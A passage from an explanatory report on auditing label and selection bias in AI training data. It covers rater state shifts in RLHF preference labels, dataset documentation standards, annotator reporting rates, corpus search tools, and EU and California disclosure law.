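The measures above treat annotators' prejudices as fairly stable. A framework from July 2026, revised that September, addresses whether stressful work could also shift their judgements. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply the idea to preference labels for chatbots. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training with a reward model.) They define a *rater state shift* as a sustained, systematic change in a rater's state, including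 mood and attention, during annotation. The shift is a *confound* if the label reflects that state instead of a stable judgement about the reply.

If a fraction f of labels come from raters in a shifted state, and the shift changes the probability of preferring a certain reply by δ, the average probability across all labels changes by f · δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The fitted reward gap is then ln(0.53 / 0.47), or 0.12. At a tilt strength of 10, a chat model that was equally likely to give either reply before training would give the favoured one 77% of the time.

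More labels don't remove the shift if the working conditions stay the same. Raters who share those conditions may also make correlated judgements, which reduces the effective number of raters. For groups of n raters with a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes any shift harder to measure precisely, but doesn't change its average size.

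These values are all illustrative. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters who supply preference labels, and most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't claim that strained raters have affected any particular model.

One hypothesis is that raters under strain will prefer replies that comfort the user immediately and unconditionally, and delay practical advice. One of its five predictions is that this preference grows as raters see more distressing material. Outsiders can't test that prediction without companies' records, so the proposed audit looks for the preference indirectly, in models' replies. It uses 200 prompts: 50 about trauma, 50 about loneliness, 50 neutral ones, and 50 on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times, and software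 measures features such as how early a reply acknowledges the user's feelings.

The paper also describes a planned pilot with three versions of Tülu 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training. It reports no results from either the audit or the pilot. Even a successful pilot would show only that the measurements are reliable and can detect differences in style. A comforting style could also have come from GPT-4o, whose ratings were among the preference labels for Tülu 3, or from a deliberate choice by developers.

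The hypothesis would be easier to test on the labels themselves. If a company kept timestamps and rater identities, an auditor could check whether each rater's choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. A stronger test would show raters the same pair of replies at random points, so that differences between replies could not explain a shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest experiments that compare raters under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review. As with fatigue, a shift would count as label bias only if it affected some social groups more than others.

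### Telling label bias from selection bias

None of these measures alone can separate label bias from selection bias in a dataset without outside information, but two of them together can. An auditor needs a second pool of annotators to relabel a random part of the collection and to label a new random sample of posts from the population that the model will serve. The auditor can then compare three rates of offensive posts for group B.

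| Fault in the data | Original labels, collected posts | Second pool, collected posts | Second pool, fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | 28% | 10% | 10% |
| Selection bias | 28% | 28% | 10% |
| Both | 28% | 18% | 10% |

The original labels and the second pool's labels cover the same posts, so the change between them measures the labelling fault. The same annotators labelled the collected posts and the fresh sample, so the change between those measures the selection fault. The last row describes a collection that kept all 100 offensive posts but only 450 of the 900 harmless ones, and the original annotators wrongly flagged 54 of those 450 as offensive. Labelling accounts for 10 percentage points of the excess and selection for 8.

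The auditor should also count individual wrong labels, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If annotators flagged 50 harmless posts and missed 50 offensive ones, the overall share of posts flagged would be correct even though 100 labels were wrong.

The fresh sample takes the most work. Estimating a rate of 10% to within 2 percentage points takes about 860 posts for each group. If hate speech makes up 1% of posts, estimating its rate to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 4,200 posts, nearly all of them harmless. This is one reason dataset builders often search for keywords instead.

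An easier check, based on Favier and colleagues' model of label bias, is to see how often annotators flag plainly harmless posts such as "good morning". In the model, annotators wrongly flag these posts as often as a group's other harmless posts, whereas selection bias would leave their labels correct. If annotators flagged 20% of group B's plainest greetings, selection bias could not be the whole explanation. Correct labels on greetings would not rule out label bias, however, because real annotators could still flag most posts that contain a reclaimed slur.

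Once relabelling reveals a labelling fault, paired texts and added context can help find its cause. If extra context changes the labels, the project can show annotators more of the conversation. If a mixed-effects model shows that only some annotators react to a dialect, changing the pool of annotators may help. If the whole pool reacts to it, revising the instructions is a better first step.

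## Auditing corpora and documenting annotation

Only someone who has the data can relabel a sample of it or compare groups of annotators. Outside auditors seldom have all the records they need.

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The text before and after filtering | Whose writing, and which subjects, the filters removed |
| The filter rules, including word lists and cut-offs | Which rule removed a passage |
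| The annotators' instructions | Whether a label breaks the project's policy or applies it |
| A description of the annotator pool | Whose judgements the labels represent |
| Each annotator's labels | Who disagreed with whom, and about what |

Without the annotation instructions, an auditor can't tell whether the annotator who labelled "I hate boomers" as "not hate speech" made a mistake. Ziems and colleagues call the record of a dataset's origins and later changes its *data provenance*, and argue that this record makes models easier to audit.

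### Questions about annotators

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes that every language dataset come with a written description of its texts, the people who produced them and the people who annotated them. For annotators, the description covers age, gender, race or ethnicity, first language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. The paper asks for the same details about whoever wrote the annotation guidelines, which is sensible because those people decide which labels are right when annotators apply written rules.

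*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, borrows its format from the specification sheets that come with electronic components. Its questions cover a dataset from the reasons for creating it to its maintenance. They include who collected the data (for instance, students, crowdworkers or contractors), how much they earned, and whether the builders kept the raw data after cleaning and labelling. The format suits any kind of data, so it goes into less detail about annotators' backgrounds.

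Díaz and colleagues (2022) wrote *CrowdWorkSheets* specifically for annotation. Their questions include the following, in paraphrase:

- Which parts of the task are subjective, and what does the project assume about its annotators?
- What exact instructions did the annotators receive?
- Should some perspectives count for more than others, and would any be harmful to include?
- Does the pool include members of the communities that a model trained on the data may affect?
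- How do the annotators' individual answers relate to the final labels?
- Can annotators withdraw their data later?

The question about perspectives is the hardest to answer honestly. If a project explains whose judgement should count for more, it describes part of its intended distribution, and an auditor can compare the labels with that description.

Other formats include model cards (2019), which describe finished models, and Data Cards (2022), which describe datasets. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an analysis of many model cards, which found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

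### How often researchers answer them

The newest count is in *Who Annotates in NLP?* by Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), who searched the main computational linguistics venues for papers likely to involve human annotation and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. On a test set of 72 tasks, the model matched the researchers' agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people working separately matched each other (79.2%).

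| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Guidelines complete enough to reuse | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The researchers used lenient criteria for some of these figures. If a paper described its annotators as experts, they counted that as information about education, and they accepted indirect clues to where annotators lived, such as a job at an American university. The figure for guidelines is less certain than those for age and gender, because people often disagreed about whether a paper's guidelines were complete.

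Many of the omissions are harmless, since an annotator's age hardly matters when the task is to check a translation. But 423 of the 1,901 tasks from 2022 to 2025 concerned subjective language, such as hate speech or humour. Only 138 of all the tasks reported annotators' age, so even if all of those were subjective, at least two-thirds of the 423 left it out. By the same calculation, at least 96% left out political orientation, even though annotators' political and racial attitudes predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts better than their race did.

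In 2022, the field's main association introduced a responsible research checklist, which prompts authors to consider how they annotated their data. Reporting of annotation was already improving, and it improved more slowly afterwards. Kunilovskaya and colleagues find no evidence that the checklist had a substantial immediate effect, though they suggest it may have formalised habits that were already spreading. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output gave fewer details than papers that built datasets.

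Few papers preserve annotators' disagreement. The researchers found 14 tasks (0.5%) in which the final data recorded a distribution of labels, compared with 336 that used a majority vote. For about three-quarters of tasks, the papers described no method of resolving disagreements. Some of these tasks needed none, because each item had only one annotator or the ratings were averaged.

Companies disclose even less about the data behind their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. They met 31% of the indicators on how they acquired data and 15% of those on its properties. The five indicators on properties cover the data's size, its mix of languages and subjects, outsiders' access to it, and whether outsiders could recreate it. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, met none of them. IBM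 met all five, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size.

Two of the indicators concern people who produce new training data. One covers their instructions, and the other covers their pay, location and legal protections. Neither covers their age, ethnicity or beliefs, so a company could get a perfect score without revealing enough for an auditor to look for label bias. The index describes the companies' leading models as of May 2025, all of which they have since replaced.

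Downloadable models are not much easier to audit. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Some models, including Apertus and OLMo, are fully documented, but they are exceptions.

Records of who annotated a dataset can reveal a skew that is not visible in the labels alone. Ziems and colleagues describe OpenAssistant Conversations, for which more than 13,000 volunteers wrote and rated chatbot replies. Of these annotators, 89.1% identified as male, and their median age was 26. Users can therefore see that the dataset's preference labels come mostly from young men. If a company does not publish such figures, its pool of annotators may be equally skewed without users knowing.

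### The privacy cost

Detailed records can also expose the annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce parts of a 2023 paper on online attacks in Singapore as an example of thorough reporting. The paper's 14 annotators came from a freelancing website. Ten were women, and eight were under 30. One identified as Minang, one as Javanese and one as being from Flores. The paper lists each characteristic separately, which offers some protection. If it had published every annotator's full profile beside their labels, someone who knew the only Minang annotator might have been able to look up how they judged comments about religion.

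Combining even a few characteristics can make annotators identifiable. Two genders, five age bands, six ethnic groups and four levels of education make 240 possible profiles. If 100 annotators were each equally likely to have any of these profiles, about 66 would have one that nobody else shared. Real pools are less evenly spread, so fewer people would be unique, but those with unusual profiles are often the minority annotators whose judgements an auditor most wants to study. Orlikowski and colleagues' language model learned to recognise individual annotators by their rare combinations of characteristics.

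A project can reduce the risk of annotators being identified by using broad age bands, replacing names with random identifiers and giving full profiles only to approved researchers. Publishing only totals for the whole pool is safer, but it prevents anyone outside the project from testing whether women and men labelled the same posts differently. Annotators should also be free to refuse questions about themselves, although the remaining answers may then not represent the whole pool. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive details that a task doesn't need. A few questions about relevant attitudes may be worth the risk when annotators judge sexism or racism, but not when they assign grammatical labels.

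### Searching a corpus

Auditing a pre-training corpus starts with finding out what it contains. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) introduced tools for counting and searching text in corpora of this size, and used them to run sixteen analyses of ten corpora, on topics such as duplicates, toxic language and personal information. Ziems and colleagues cite this and earlier work as finding that English C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, and that most of its documents date from after 2011.

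Newer tools can look up a phrase of any length. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "the nurse said that she" begins are next to each other in this list. To count them, the program finds the first and the last by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. An auditor can then search for "the nurse said that he" and compare the two counts almost instantly.

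*OLMoTrace* (2025) takes a reply from an OLMo model and finds long passages in the training data that match parts of it word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that document, but the model might have written the same sentence without it. A stereotype expressed in new words may have no match.

An auditor also can't tell from a phrase count how writers used the phrase. If a search for "women can't drive" returns thousands of pages, some will make the claim and others will mock it. An auditor could read a random 200 of them. If 60% rejected the claim, the share among all the pages would probably be between 53% and 67%. The auditor's reading is a form of annotation, so a second person should judge the same pages.

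### Sampling text around the filters

Random samples contain few examples of rare kinds of writing. African American English (AAE) made up about 0.07% of C4's documents, so a random sample of 10,000 would include about seven. To read 400 AAE documents, an auditor would need a random sample of over half a million documents or a classifier to find likely examples. A classifier makes the search practical but will miss some kinds of AAE, so the auditor should also read some of the documents it rejected.

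Van Oort and colleagues describe how the developers of the Dutch GPT-NL corpus used samples to set their filters. The developers ran a representative sample of each dataset through the early filters and scored it for five languages and eleven other features, such as repeated lines. Staff then read examples from different score ranges, especially those close to a cut-off. Because a language filter might score Dutch dialects as "less Dutch" and delete them, the developers adjusted the cut-offs separately for each dataset.

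Reading texts near a cut-off is a good way to check it, because a small change to the cut-off affects only those texts. However, the staff did this reading before another step removed harmful language. Checking whether that step deleted harmless dialect or reclaimed slurs would require a sample of the text it removed.

The team also rated each dataset's risks, published the ratings with the corpus, and planned to repeat high-risk datasets less often in training. It kept some historical archives that contain a lot of harmful material because they document Dutch culture, and advised other developers to inspect them before use. Because the team explained this decision, outsiders can examine its reasons and disagree.

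Small samples can miss a serious fault. The GPT-NL team read 100 documents to check the software that replaces personal information, and found nothing that the software had missed. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% of documents, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no failures about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a collection of a million documents, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 failures.

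Comparing the text before and after filtering shows what the filters did, but it requires both versions. Dodge and colleagues could make the comparison for C4 because its source, Common Crawl, is public and C4's builders had published the list of words used to filter it. If a developer releases only the filtered text, an auditor can see that a dialect is rare but not whether it was rare before filtering.

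When a corpus has gone through several filters, the auditor should run each one on the full original collection. Suppose a word list would delete 40 of a group's 100 documents and a classifier would delete 30, with 25 documents caught by both. If the word list runs first, the classifier deletes only five more documents and looks almost harmless. If the classifier runs first, it deletes 30 and the word list deletes 15. The final corpus is the same either way, but a log of deletions would list most of them under whichever filter ran first.

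### Judgements from 87 countries

An auditor who knows nothing about a dataset's annotators can still check whose judgements its labels resemble. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) did this with 600 short texts, half from a dataset about whether behaviour is socially acceptable and half from one about hate speech. Over more than a year, 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries gave 16,299 judgements of these texts on a website that let them compare their answers with other people's.

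For each demographic group, the researchers averaged the volunteers' answers to each text and calculated how closely the averages correlated with the dataset's labels and with the output of several models, including GPT-4 and Perspective API. The labels and model output correlated most with the answers of Western, white, younger and college-educated people, and less with those of non-binary people and people whose first language was not English.

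The study's main advantage is that it can compare labels and models of any origin on the same scale, but it has limits as a measure of label bias. Correlation does not measure differences in strictness, so a group that rated every text one point more hateful than the labels would appear to agree with them perfectly. The participants were volunteers who judged texts in English, so those from a given country may not have been typical of its population.

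Small groups can also appear to disagree with the labels more than they do. Each of the 600 texts received about 27 judgements, so most groups contributed only a few per text. Suppose that two groups' true average judgements both correlate at 0.7 with the labels, and that the correlation between any two members of the same group is 0.3. If 15 people from one group and two from the other judged each text, the observed correlations would be about 0.65 for the first group and 0.48 for the second.

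Poor agreement between a second pool of annotators and the original labels shows that the second group would have labelled the texts differently, but not that the original labels were wrong. Low agreement outside the West would be a reason to revise the labels if they support a rule meant to apply in 87 countries. An auditor of a moderation service used only in Singapore would need to ask people there.

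### What a finished model can reveal

Anyone with access to a chatbot can test its output, even if the company discloses nothing about its data. Such tests also measure the model people use, including any effects of its hidden instructions and later safety training. A biased corpus matters less if none of its bias reaches users, and a model can still be biased even if its developers have checked each dataset separately.

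A biased reply doesn't show where the bias came from. If a chatbot describes a writer of AAE as unintelligent, the model may have learned the association from web pages, or a filter may have deleted more positive examples of the dialect. Preference annotators may also have marked the dialect down, or the company may have built its reward model on an already biased language model.

Testing saved versions of the model from each stage of training can narrow down where an association came from. If the pre-trained version already has it, the preference annotators can't have introduced it, though they may have strengthened it. If it first appears after preference training, the labels become a likely source, but the training method or the reward model could also be responsible. A pre-trained model may need differently worded prompts, and the change in wording can itself affect the result. The strongest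 test is to alter the suspected data and retrain the model, as researchers did when they swapped pronouns, but few outsiders have the data or the computing power.

A model can give unbiased replies even when its training data is biased. Preference training taught GPT-4 to describe African Americans kindly, but it still judged writers of African American English harshly. Models can also do well on a published test because its questions were in their training data. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they assessed adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their tests. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM provided what outsiders would need to repeat its evaluation.

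### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act sets the most specific legal duties on label bias. Article 10 covers *high-risk* systems, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams. Companies that train these systems must manage how they collect, annotate, label and clean their data. They must state what the data are supposed to measure, look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the intended purpose.

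Article 10's requirements cover both selection bias and label bias. The duty to state what the data are measuring is directly relevant to proxy labels. But a general chatbot or a forum's toxicity filter doesn't normally count as high-risk, so Article 10 would not apply to most of the datasets discussed here. Companies must also document their labelling procedures for the authorities, though not for the public.

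Article 10 also lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they meet strict safeguards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and models. It also proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to start on 2 August 2026 under the original Act. For uses such as recruitment, the proposal would allow a delay until 2 December 2027. Companies can find the date that applies to them in the current consolidated text of the Act.

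Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Under the European Commission's template, they must list the main datasets and, for text they collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

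A summary like this can show that a developer collected text from a particular forum, but not how much of it survived the filters. Developers must describe how they removed illegal content, but they don't have to publish the classifier's cut-offs, the instructions given to annotators or a description of the annotator pool. An auditor could use the summary to choose which sites to examine, but would need more information to measure label bias.

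Since January 2026, California has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must list the types of labels in any labelled datasets and state whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why. The law doesn't require developers to describe who assigned the labels.

American federal rules on "ideological neutrality" do little to help auditors of training data. A July 2025 executive order applies the rules to language models that federal agencies buy, and focuses on the models' output. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing material such as system prompts, specifications or evaluations, without releasing the corpus or the labels.
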